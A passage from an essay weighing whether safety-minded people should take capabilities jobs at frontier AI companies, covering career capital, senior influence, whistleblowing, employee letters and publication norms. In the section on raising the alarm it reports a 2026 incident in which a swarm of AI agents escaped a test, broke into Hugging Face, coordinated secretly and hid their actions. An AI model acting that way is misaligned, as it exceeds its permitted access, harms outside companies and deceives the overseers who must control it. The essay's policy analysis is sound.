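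Staying longer is even harder to justify. Suppose her first year on the training team teaches her skills worth 2h a year, her second adds 1h and her third adds 0.5h. She does harm of h in each of the first two years but 2h in the third, because she is now good at the job. If she has a 50 percent chance of moving to safety work, she would need to do one year of it to make up for the harm of her first year, two for the second and eight for the third, even without counting the safety work she has put off. If junior people are allowed more risk because they are learning, that allowance should run out as they learn less and contribute more. For a fast learner, that could be well before her first promotion.

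### What short timelines change

In the 2024 revision of its guide, 80,000 Hours gives two reasons why career capital matters more at the start of a career. A junior person's work probably has little direct effect, and she has more time to use what she learns. If AGI makes most human expertise obsolete in five years, the second reason disappears, because a 23-year-old and a 50-year-old have the same five years to use a new skill. The younger one may still have more to learn, but the older one may be able to start useful work immediately.

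80,000 Hours has since come to expect AGI sooner. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) called it plausible that frontier companies would develop AGI within the next decade. By July 2026, the organisation thought it quite plausible that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, would arrive within five years. Its job board manager wrote that this was becoming an "all-hands-on-deck situation", and stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

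However, the board kept the junior jobs in those fields and slightly widened its criteria for them, because they build career capital. Many charities in global health and animal welfare, for example, expect staff to judge carefully how confident they should be and to compare options by expected value, and both habits are useful in AI work. The manager hopes people who take these jobs will later use their skills on AI.

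So even an organisation that expects transformative AI soon may think junior people should spend some of the remaining time learning, which supports one part of the case for the exception. But a junior job at a malaria charity doesn't speed up AI, so the learning doesn't have to make up for any harm. If anything, the policy shows that junior people can build relevant skills far from a frontier company. The policy also relies on the same hope that they will later change fields, and 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many it expects to do so.

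Todd thinks people should weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. In the interview by Qureshi, he describes scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone has to plan for the earliest date. A recent graduate has much less influence now than a senior government official, so she can sensibly prepare for a later date while the official acts now. This is good advice for a movement whose members can prepare for different dates. But it isn't a reason for the graduate to prepare by working on a team that trains AI models, because if AGI did come in 2029, she would have brought it slightly closer and then run out of time to help.

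### Skill, access and the type of project

Career stage is a convenient test because anyone can check it, but it is only a rough guide to how much someone will speed up AI. That depends more on their skill, the equipment and information they can use, and what they work on.

Those things used to go together more often. When Critch wrote his advice, a typical junior researcher was at a university, had modest skills and a few chips, and worked on something unrelated to the largest models. A new employee at a frontier company may also have modest skills, but she can use the company's chips, code and secret methods from her first week. If AI systems can also write code and run experiments for her, she may achieve more than an experienced researcher could have a few years earlier.

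An exception based only on career stage would therefore allow some of the wrong people to take these jobs. It would let a brilliant 22-year-old work on the largest training runs, but not let a 45-year-old software engineer retrain by building a tool that reads X-rays. The engineer would probably do less harm, and may have as much to learn about machine learning as any student. 80,000 Hours' guide also treats career changers much like people who are starting out.

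A better exception would cover learners of any age, as long as they aren't doing AGI-bottleneck work and can keep a dangerous discovery to themselves. Most students would qualify, as would junior staff at companies that only apply existing models. The graduate would not qualify if she took the offer, because she would be using a frontier company's resources to make training cheaper. Expert 1 might still advise her to accept if she could expect to move to the safety team soon.

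Under this exception, how much risk people could take would also depend on the work they were doing. A doctoral student could choose her thesis topic mainly for what it would teach her. If she then interned for a summer on a company's largest training run, she would need as good a reason as the permanent staff would.

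## Does a senior researcher's influence justify the job?

Suppose the company that made the graduate an offer also asks an experienced researcher to lead the training team. She has little left to learn, so an exception for learners doesn't cover her. She might argue that her influence justifies the job, since executives may listen if she asks for a later release or a bigger safety team. But her seniority would also let her speed up AI much more than the graduate could. She would decide what many engineers work on, and some top researchers may get as much done as dozens of average ones.

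Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey would favour taking a capabilities job to lobby for work on AI risk if the job is very senior, and oppose it if the job is junior. Two considerations on the expert's list help explain this. Worried people inside a company can build support for safety, but faster AI progress leaves them less time to reach influential positions. A junior engineer who makes training cheaper, hoping to run the team one day, is reducing the time she has to get promoted.

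Expert 8 thinks much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on colleagues rather than from their research, because other teams will have to apply what they discover. Expert 10 calls employees part of an organisation's "conscience" and advises them to spend at least 95 percent of their working time doing their job well, and the rest asking about the company's decisions and objecting when they are unhappy. The expert's reason is that criticism is far more powerful from a high performer. This advice is awkward for the head of a training team, because the work that would earn her this influence would also speed up AI.

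80,000 Hours is more doubtful. Its careers guide says the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus for someone who will do good in other ways. Complaints often make no difference, and someone who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for it is weak.

Some senior jobs, such as the fundraising and publicity roles that Expert 1 warns against, give a person a lot of influence over the speed of AI but little over anything else. By the earlier estimate for 2023, each extra billion dollars brings AGI half a day to two days closer. A finance chief who raised ten billion that wouldn't otherwise have gone into AI could therefore speed up AGI more than an outstanding researcher does in five years. She would also be in a poor position to argue for a slowdown after promising investors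 growth.

### Can anyone measure good faith?

Expert 11 thinks the risk from AI depends mainly on whether the first two to five large companies to develop transformative AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. They would need enough trust to agree on norms and to keep many smaller companies from doing something rash. The expert therefore thinks a capabilities job at a large company is probably worth taking if the person has enough influence to add significantly to that trust.

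Expert 11 thinks a 1 percent contribution justifies the job, 10 percent is more than enough, and 0.1 percent might be too little. For example, suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would turn on them if it got transformative AI first. An OpenAI employee who lowers the leaders' estimate to 39 percent, without deceiving them, has made a contribution of about 1 percent. Expert 11 doesn't say whether 1 percent means one percentage point or a hundredth of the original figure.

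To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a betrayal between companies would add ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and, as in an earlier example, losing a year of preparation would add one. If the real chance of betrayal falls by as much as the estimate does, a 1 percent contribution is worth about five weeks of preparation, and a 0.1 percent contribution three or four days. The smaller contribution could easily justify the job of an average researcher, who brings AGI about two hours closer over five years, but not that of an outstanding researcher, who brings it four to five days closer. A single threshold for everyone therefore seems wrong, since people who speed up AI more need to contribute more trust.

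Nobody could measure such a contribution directly. Executives might not say honestly how likely they thought a competitor was to betray them, and their estimates would change with every product launch. If each executive's estimate moved by about ten points between two surveys for unrelated reasons, detecting an average shift of one point would require answers from about 400 executives. Even then, nobody would know which employee had caused the shift.

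Expert 11 says people shouldn't do capabilities research anywhere if they can't judge social situations well enough to know whether they are contributing. Taken literally, that rules out nearly everyone, because hardly anyone could tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent. In practice, the advice will mostly discourage people who are modest about their social judgement, and they may not be the ones with the worst judgement.

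Larger changes in trust would be easier to see, and there is some evidence that trust matters as much as the expert thinks. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving Anthropic after leading a research infrastructure team there. Zarkesh writes that staff who believed Anthropic would do more good than its competitors had an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which made compromises on safety easier to justify. By this account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

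IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report on the letter, adds that Zarkesh blames much of this on Anthropic's distrust of competitors, above all OpenAI. Zarkesh wants the two chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, to talk to each other more, and now admits having been too prejudiced against Altman. But Zarkesh reached that view through hundreds of conversations after leaving Anthropic. If that is typical, a senior person inside one company may be poorly placed to build trust in another.

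### Can an insider raise the alarm?

Other worried researchers plan to stay inside so they can warn the public if something goes badly wrong. Opponents object that companies will reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a newcomer would see less than the worried people already there. They also think an insider can give only one warning, because the company can keep her away from sensitive research afterwards even if the law protects her from dismissal. She may therefore save her warning until it is too late. Evidence that convinces her may also fail to convince politicians or the public.

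So far, access at OpenAI seems to have depended less on rank than the first objection assumes. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) relays a Reuters investigation that found much of the company's code was in one shared store. Staff who could open it could read technical details of unrelated projects, though OpenAI says it protected its most sensitive projects separately.

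A person's role can also give them access. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, became OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and investigated the attack. He wasn't an executive, but he had worked on AI safety for years, and a new graduate wouldn't have got that job. Newcomers will probably see less in future because OpenAI has been tightening its security. It has good reason to, since police arrested one of its engineers in October on suspicion of bugging a conference room used by its leaders.

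Korbak's story is also relevant to the second objection. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had spent months warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He believes OpenAI fired him for these warnings, although the company told him it was because of how he communicated with METR.

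OpenAI's research leaders said the three safety researchers it fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company hasn't given enough detail for outsiders to judge. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs, and say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. That work is close to the trust-building Expert 11 recommends, and it requires talking to outsiders a great deal.

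So an insider can warn colleagues many times before anything happens to her, and she can keep warning the public after she leaves. Coxon was still giving interviews outside Anthropic's headquarters in November, two months after he resigned. The objection is therefore wrong about arguments, since people can keep making them after they leave. But it is roughly right about evidence, because people who have left get no new evidence and what they know goes out of date quickly.

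Coxon's case also shows how hard it is to convince outsiders. His posts mostly reported what he and his colleagues believed, which other people couldn't check. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised legislation to pause AI development, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But President Trump has dismissed the need for any slowdown. In November investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest stock market debut ever, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). By then Coxon thought only political action would slow the companies.

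The evidence about Hugging Face was much clearer. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, that they belonged to a secretly coordinating group of roughly 1,200, and that many had tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". An insider who helps outsiders examine the evidence may therefore achieve more than one who asks the public to believe her.

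Outside access still has limits. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

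### What have insiders changed?

The same opponents think nobody who joins now could steer a company towards caution. They say a new recruit would have to become influential, keep her own views, push the company against its financial interests, and withstand the backlash. The record at OpenAI strongly supports their view.

OpenAI's staff were most powerful in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. According to Fortune (2023), the threat of mass departures brought him back after Microsoft's chief executive guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had a seat on the board, which is about as much formal influence as a senior researcher can have. He first sided against Altman, then changed his mind. The staff used their power to defeat a board that had accused Altman of dishonesty, and they could do so partly because Microsoft wanted to hire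 them.

The resignations from OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024 alerted the public but didn't save the team. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's clearest concession that spring was to stop silencing former employees, which it did only after a public outcry.

Seven people who left OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety, had a much larger effect by founding Anthropic. Founding the company may be the most that insiders worried about safety have ever achieved, but it also added another frontier company to the race.

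Staff have done better when they asked the company to give up less. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that spends on elections. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees challenged the company's head of global affairs about the group at a tense meeting in May 2026. On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, also credits the employees.

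No accident or new law explains that statement, so staff pressure probably caused it. But OpenAI gave up little by making it, and one of the group's operatives had described the company as a funder with "a say". *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees went further and gave more than $215,000 of their own money to an opposing group. By comparison, Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in funding.

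Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He got more than 250 colleagues to back a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative, as NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) recounts. He didn't get those limits, and announced his resignation in July 2026. Google says it opposes such uses, but Turner points out that its commitments aren't binding. The staff were asking Google to impose terms on a powerful government customer, which is much harder than getting it to publish a blog post.

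### Who was behind the July letter?

The largest joint action by staff so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed when it appeared, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

A count quoted by Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, shows how uneven the support was:

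| Company | Signatories on 28 July 2026 | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3 percent |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9 percent |

The shares are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than others. That makes the letter more impressive, but also harder to describe as employees putting pressure on their leaders, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it himself.

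The companies' responses also required little of them. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the government, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). That headline overstates the request, because the letter's signers asked for the means to slow down later and left open whether anyone should use them.

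The modest wording helped people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The wording also means that the signatures can't be counted as votes for a pause. Still, the letter let staff at competing companies see how many others wanted a way to slow down together, which is roughly the good faith Expert 11 has in mind. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing.

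### What caused the pauses?

The Hugging Face attack is the best explanation for what OpenAI did that summer. OpenAI disclosed the attack about a week before the letter appeared, and Altman cited the attack when he said the industry might have to pace itself. The company also had a commercial reason to act, because customers won't trust agents that break into other businesses.

The security work followed the same order. Staff had warned OpenAI's executives and board for years about weak protection of its research, according to Mediafax. In August, after the attack, OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Brockman describing this as a pause in a quarter of the company's production engineering projects. The earlier warnings may have helped OpenAI decide what to fix, but they hadn't persuaded it to stop other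 work.

Employees may have had more effect in September. Three days after Coxon resigned, Altman told staff OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with competitors. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* links this to warnings from OpenAI's scientists and former employees of leading AI companies. Altman had already raised the idea in July, so the warnings probably affected when he acted and how firmly he spoke more than what he believed. The article also notes that antitrust law could obstruct an agreement between companies, which is an obstacle employees can't remove.

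Even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, can apparently help to delay a particular model without stopping the next one. By late November, OpenAI had paused some internal training and postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. Anthropic had also delayed a stage of training for safety reasons. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying reporting by Axios, says staff at both companies thought some unreleased models might never be safe to release. Pachocki publicly called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only days earlier.

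On 2 December Amodei announced several steps to slow development of Anthropic's next model. Zarkesh's letter had just become news, but Anthropic had confirmed one of the steps, the training delay, more than a week before, so the letter can't have caused it. The dismissed OpenAI researchers may have had some influence on the November agreements with outside assessors, since their letter had urged OpenAI not to abandon METR. But OpenAI had made the underlying promise before it fired them, so at most they made it more embarrassing to break.

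### Should senior people face a stricter norm?

Pauses like these would rarely delay AGI by as much as an outstanding capabilities researcher speeds it up. Suppose a company with a third of the field's labour stops for two weeks. By the earlier formula, AGI then arrives about 1.6 days later. If the head of the training team made the pause ten percentage points more likely, she delayed AGI by about four hours on average. She would have to do that nearly 30 times to offset the four or five days an outstanding researcher takes off the timeline. This comparison leaves out any safety work the company does during a pause, which could matter more than the delay.

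An agreement between all the companies would change the result. If she made a three-month pause across the whole industry ten percentage points more likely, the expected delay would be about nine days. Few people could do that, and technical brilliance wouldn't be enough without trusted contacts at other companies and in government.

The default should therefore be stricter for senior capabilities jobs than for junior ones. The harm from leading a training team, raising money or generating publicity is fairly predictable, while the influence is uncertain and may disappear when it conflicts with a large contract or a popular chief executive. Someone who wants an exception should name a decision that she could change and that matters enough to outweigh the harm her work would do. Expecting to have a say in decisions isn't enough, given what happened to Sutskever.

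Senior people can have more freedom to take jobs that consist of influencing what a company does. Examples include head of security and roles with written authority to delay a release or give outside investigators access. Carlsmith's work on how Claude should behave is closer to this kind of job than to running a training team. Seniority helps because an experienced person is harder to ignore, and she doesn't have to make AI more capable to earn her colleagues' attention.

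## Does fear of speeding up AI stop useful work?

A norm against speeding up AI can also do harm if people take it too far. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (307th, October 2023) described the alignment community as "becoming paralyzed", because almost anything people do with AI can be said to shorten timelines.

307th distinguishes three ways of slowing AI down. Governments can restrict everyone, companies can agree to stop together, or worried individuals can hold back on their own. 307th objects to the last of these, and gives examples of people recommending or practising it:

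- Zvi warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities. He also worried about people who fund AI companies or build promising applications.
- Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, asked people who push the frontier for its own sake to stop. He also praised DeepMind for publicising AlphaStar, one of its AI systems, less than it could have.
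- MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. Someone involved in the work later wrote that they had been too secretive. They had feared that if they even talked to other alignment researchers, a useful way of thinking would eventually reach OpenAI.

307th thinks this caution does a lot of harm. If worried people avoid AI companies, those companies will hire fewer alignment researchers and pay less attention to alignment research. Governments may also stop listening to warnings, because if everyone who worries about AI stays out of the field, its experts will tell governments there is nothing to worry about. The best-known signatories of a 2023 public statement about the risk of extinction from AI had advanced AI themselves.

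One commenter thought this was backwards, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, are credible partly because they don't work for a leading company. 307th answered that both became eminent by publishing capabilities research, which the norm discourages even more than work at a secretive company. The commenter replied that a shortage of such people would take decades to matter. That is a good answer for anyone who expects AGI soon, since a student who starts a doctorate today won't be as eminent as Bengio by 2030.

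Another commenter argued that even mistaken caution would be defensible, because it would slow capabilities research more than alignment research. But it would probably slow alignment research more, because cautious people make up a much larger share of that field.

The essay is much less convincing about how common the problem is. Most of its examples show people recommending restraint, and only the MIRI example clearly shows researchers withholding alignment work. 307th also mentions students who give up on a doctorate and engineers who abandon an app, but gives no numbers.

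### Four things people call paralysis

Fear of speeding up AI could stop useful work in at least four ways. A mathematics student might read Zvi's warning and become an actuary instead of entering the field. A researcher might drop a promising interpretability project because it could also make models more efficient. Another might finish a similar project but keep the results to herself. A fourth person might reconsider whether to take a job whenever she reads a new argument, and spend a year neither taking it nor looking for another.

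If the graduate turns down the training team and joins a university lab, she has made a decision, possibly a good one, so saying no isn't in itself paralysis. Fear has done damage only if she overestimated the harm of joining the team and gave up something more valuable than what she did instead.

| Problem | What would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Not entering the field | Able people who chose less useful work and give this fear as the main reason | Rejection, lack of funding, or a preference for another career |
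| Avoiding useful topics | Researchers abandoning projects that well-informed colleagues think are worth the risk | Projects that weren't working |
| Withholding results | Private results that would help alignment much more than capabilities | Company secrecy, or fear that a competitor will publish first |
| Endless deliberation | People still undecided long after they stopped learning anything new | Waiting for a grant, a visa or a better offer |

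The evidence doesn't suggest that many people are staying out of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The figures don't include people who never applied, but a programme that rejects most of its applicants loses little when an average candidate stays away. Fear would matter mainly if it put off the best candidates.

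AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) has the most relevant data on attitudes. AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. About 60 percent had been involved in the field for less than two years, so they had joined while the forums were full of warnings about speeding up AI. Respondents generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. Most also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so people can want slower progress without giving up their own research.

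However, the respondents wrongly expected the rest of the field to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. This mistake could cause some of the paralysis that 307th describes. A researcher who sees nothing wrong with her project might drop it because she expects colleagues to disapprove, when most wouldn't. AE Studio didn't report whether anyone had done this. It also recruited almost entirely through forum posts and aimed the survey at people doing alignment research, so it would have missed most people who had given up that research.

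### Should researchers keep their ideas to themselves?

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (May 2024), Leake argues that researchers should share ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. Far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and they have more money, so Leake expects almost any published idea to help the builders more. Leake would hold back even ideas with a small effect, since that effect would still be in the wrong direction, and ideas that are already public, since a new post may bring them to more people's attention.

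Leake accepts that alignment research would be harder, though not impossible, if researchers couldn't read each other's work, but thinks this would still be better than casual publication. Alignment needs more work that has to happen in sequence, Leake argues, so alignment researchers gain more from extra time. Leake admits that there is no good system for sharing research privately, and thinks people who find it hard to keep their ideas to themselves should consider not thinking about AI at all.

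Because research happens in sequence, there is also a reason to avoid secrecy: researchers working on each stage need the results of the previous one. Without them, they could spend the extra time rediscovering what others had already found.

One commenter made a rough comparison based on the size of the two fields. More than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that field would grow by less than a tenth. By the earlier estimate, capabilities progress would then be less than 3 percent faster, which would bring AGI less than two months closer over five years. The commenter supposed that secrecy would make safety research half as fast, which would mean losing two and a half years' worth of safety progress over the same period. The halving is only an assumption, but on these figures secrecy would be worthwhile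 only if it slowed safety research very little.

Leake replied that some safety research, such as RLHF, helps capabilities far more than the number of safety researchers would suggest. This is a good reason to think hard before publishing similar work, but a weak reason to withhold all safety research.

Another commenter thought Leake underestimated how hard it is to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot and to get anyone to act on it. Capabilities researchers have plenty of ideas and mostly ignore new ones until somebody shows that they work. The commenter was more worried about people becoming too scared to think about capabilities, because alignment researchers need to understand how the leading AI researchers expect to reach AGI.

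Leake was milder in the comments than in the post. One aim was to get people to weigh the effects of publishing at all. Leake also considered some research fairly safe to share, such as decision theory and work on corrigibility (designing AI that lets people correct it or switch it off).

### The dispute over interpretability

The most detailed debate about publication has been over interpretability research. It began with H3, a language model design that drew on this research. Some safety researchers took H3 as a sign that interpretability was starting to advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan responded with *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), in which they looked for a general policy on publication and concluded that there wasn't one. One of them later wrote, in a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind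 much in either direction.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported interpretability research but didn't want all of it to stay public indefinitely. He expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capabilities advances first, so they would have to start working in private before that point. He guessed that the field was still far from that point in 2023 and acknowledged that secrecy would hinder its growth.

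A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* imagined a tool that could explain AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, clearly enough for a programmer to write its method of choosing moves by hand. The programmer would probably also see how to improve the method. The commenter thought existing interpretability tools were harmless only because they revealed so little, which also made them of little use for alignment.

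People who favoured publishing interpretability research thought it was unlikely to advance AI capabilities by accident, because even researchers who are trying to make training more efficient find it difficult. They also pointed out that so few people work on interpretability that even a little extra help from publication matters. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne added that academics will publish something regardless, and that interpretability papers are better than the capabilities papers they would otherwise write.

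One commenter argued that interpretability researchers need good software as well as good ideas, and that software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small faults. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. That is a large speed-up, since by the earlier estimate it would take about 2,500 extra researchers five years to produce it. The commenter deliberately assumed a large speed-up to show how valuable the tools would be.

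Hobbhahn and Chan recommended "differential publishing", in which researchers first show work with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. This is a sensible compromise if researchers can tell which work has that potential. The commenter who gave the AlphaGo example doubted that they can, and thought people often learn what an insight is good for only years after publishing it.

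Fear of speeding up AI has plainly not stopped interpretability researchers from publishing a great deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) publicly sets out the field's unsolved problems. Sharkey and Chughtai's coauthors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and many worked at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs. Outsiders can't tell how much these researchers keep back.

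Some researchers even want the side effect that worried Soares. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on Stanford University's website, credits many fundamental improvements in models to the study of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter. It urges researchers to look for more methods that lead from analysis to improvement. This makes it harder to argue that interpretability never helps capabilities, but the page counts fairly informal analysis as interpretability, so it doesn't show that the more detailed work Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind is equally risky.

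Researchers may also start to withhold ideas so that others don't beat them to a result. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that even a rumour about someone's project can now lead other people to solve the problem first with AI. So if AI researchers published fewer ideas, that alone wouldn't show that they had become more afraid of speeding up AI.

### Evidence on excessive caution

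Nobody appears to have measured how many AI researchers avoid useful work because they overestimate its effect on timelines. Research on other groups can show only that the problem is plausible.

307th blames it partly on psychology. People fear increasing the risk more than they value reducing it, and they feel more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to do. Fear also makes them doubt uncertain benefits while believing in equally uncertain harms.

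Experiments on omission bias give this some support. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that could also kill some. Many people refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. In 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb asked the questions differently and found little sign of the bias. Even if the bias is real, someone with an offer from an AI company also has a large salary as a reason to accept.

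Moral perfectionism could cause endless deliberation. In 2015 Hongfei Yang, Joachim Stoeber and Yang Wang distinguished between having high moral standards and worrying about moral mistakes. In their surveys of students, high standards were more closely linked than worry was to traits such as forgiveness. Randy Frost and Deanna Shows had earlier linked worry about mistakes of any kind to indecisiveness. So someone might be able to care just as much about AI risk while worrying less about each decision, but none of these studies followed people choosing a career.

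Biology is a better comparison, because biologists also study things that can kill many people. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States introduced strict rules for work on dangerous germs, and many scientists expected researchers to leave. In 2010, M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues tested this by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers and authors had grown, probably helped by a surge in funding. But authors left the field more quickly than before, and each paper took two to five times as much research funding. If AI is similar, caution may make research slower and more expensive without ending it, and counting researchers would not reveal the damage.

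Joanna Kempner's 2008 study shows how to measure the problem directly. She surveyed scientists whose grants, many of them for research on sexual behaviour, had come under political attack in the United States. About half of those who replied said they now removed controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. These scientists feared losing funding rather than causing a disaster, but the same questions would work for AI. Researchers could report what they had dropped or withheld in the past year and why, and independent experts could then judge whether the caution was reasonable. The survey would also need to include people who had considered the field and stayed out.

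### Does paralysis call for a looser norm?

Even if the problem is common, a looser norm may not solve it. Someone who can't decide may find it easier to follow a strict rule than to weigh each case. If the graduate has ruled out all work that makes large models cheaper to train, she can decline the offer in an afternoon and apply elsewhere, whereas estimating replaceability, career capital and value drift could take her weeks and still leave her unsure. Byrnes, who defended case-by-case decisions against 307th, finds his own decisions stressful.

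Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions when the options are hard to compare. They asked students to imagine a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered one popular CD player at a bargain price, 34 percent chose to wait and learn more. When it also offered a better model at a higher but equally good price, 46 percent chose to wait. Comparing a job at a frontier AI company with one at a non-profit is much harder than comparing two CD players.

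But a strict rule makes the other three problems worse if it covers too much. A student who believes that all AI research is harmful will quickly decide to stay out, and a researcher who follows Leake's original advice will quickly decide not to publish. These people need a narrower rule, while the person who can't decide needs a clearer one. A vague instruction to avoid anything that might speed up AI is probably the worst norm for all of them, because it covers nearly everything and doesn't help anyone decide.

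A looser norm also affects people who were never paralysed. Suppose it gets 50 people back to useful work but leads 100 others to take training jobs they would otherwise have refused. It does more good than harm only if each of the 50 does, on average, more than twice as much good as each of the 100 does harm. 307th would reject the assumption that the 100 do harm, because 307th expects capabilities jobs to do good as well.

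### Three narrower remedies

Exempting student projects, as Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey suggests, would mainly help people who are afraid to enter the field or choose a useful topic. A commenter on 307th's essay proposed that people worry little about capability externalities at first and take more care as their careers progress. Both approaches are easy to follow, but neither helps an experienced researcher, who is more likely to have results worth withholding.

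Expert 6 also suggests discussing alignment projects beforehand if they affect an AGI bottleneck. If 5 of a laboratory's 100 projects meet that description and each discussion takes two hours, the laboratory spends 10 hours on discussions, instead of the 200 it would need to discuss every project. A discussion could also correct the mistake that AE Studio found, because a researcher who expects disapproval would learn what at least one colleague thinks. She should choose someone who gains nothing from the project and treat the answer as advice, because letting any worried colleague veto a project would block too much good work.

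This remedy depends on recognising a bottleneck, which experts sometimes fail to do. Recognising one is still much easier than predicting every way a project might speed up AI.

The most direct way to stop endless deliberation is to set a deadline. Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to fill in a long questionnaire. Of those given five days to return it, 60 percent did so, compared with 42 percent of those given three weeks and 25 percent of those given no deadline. Choosing a career is much harder than filling in a questionnaire, and a deadline won't improve anyone's reasoning, but it can stop people from putting off the decision once they have nothing more to learn.

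Someone who sets a limit should also decide in advance what she will do if she is still unsure when it runs out. She could start an ordinary research project, because she can stop later. She should hold off for now on publishing a method that might make large models cheaper to train, because she can still publish it later but can never take it back.

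## How should someone decide about a particular offer?

The seven steps below cover what someone should find out before the deadline she has set for her decision. They deal with the harm first and the attractions later because, in the experiments on bargaining and investment advice, people judged the evidence less fairly once they knew which answer would pay them. If possible, she should finish the first three steps before the company names a salary.

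1. Write down what the job involves in an ordinary week, in hours. The graduate with the training-team offer could ask what the last person to join the team did last month, and who chose that work. A job with "safety" in its title might turn out to be 30 hours of making training faster and 10 hours of testing models.

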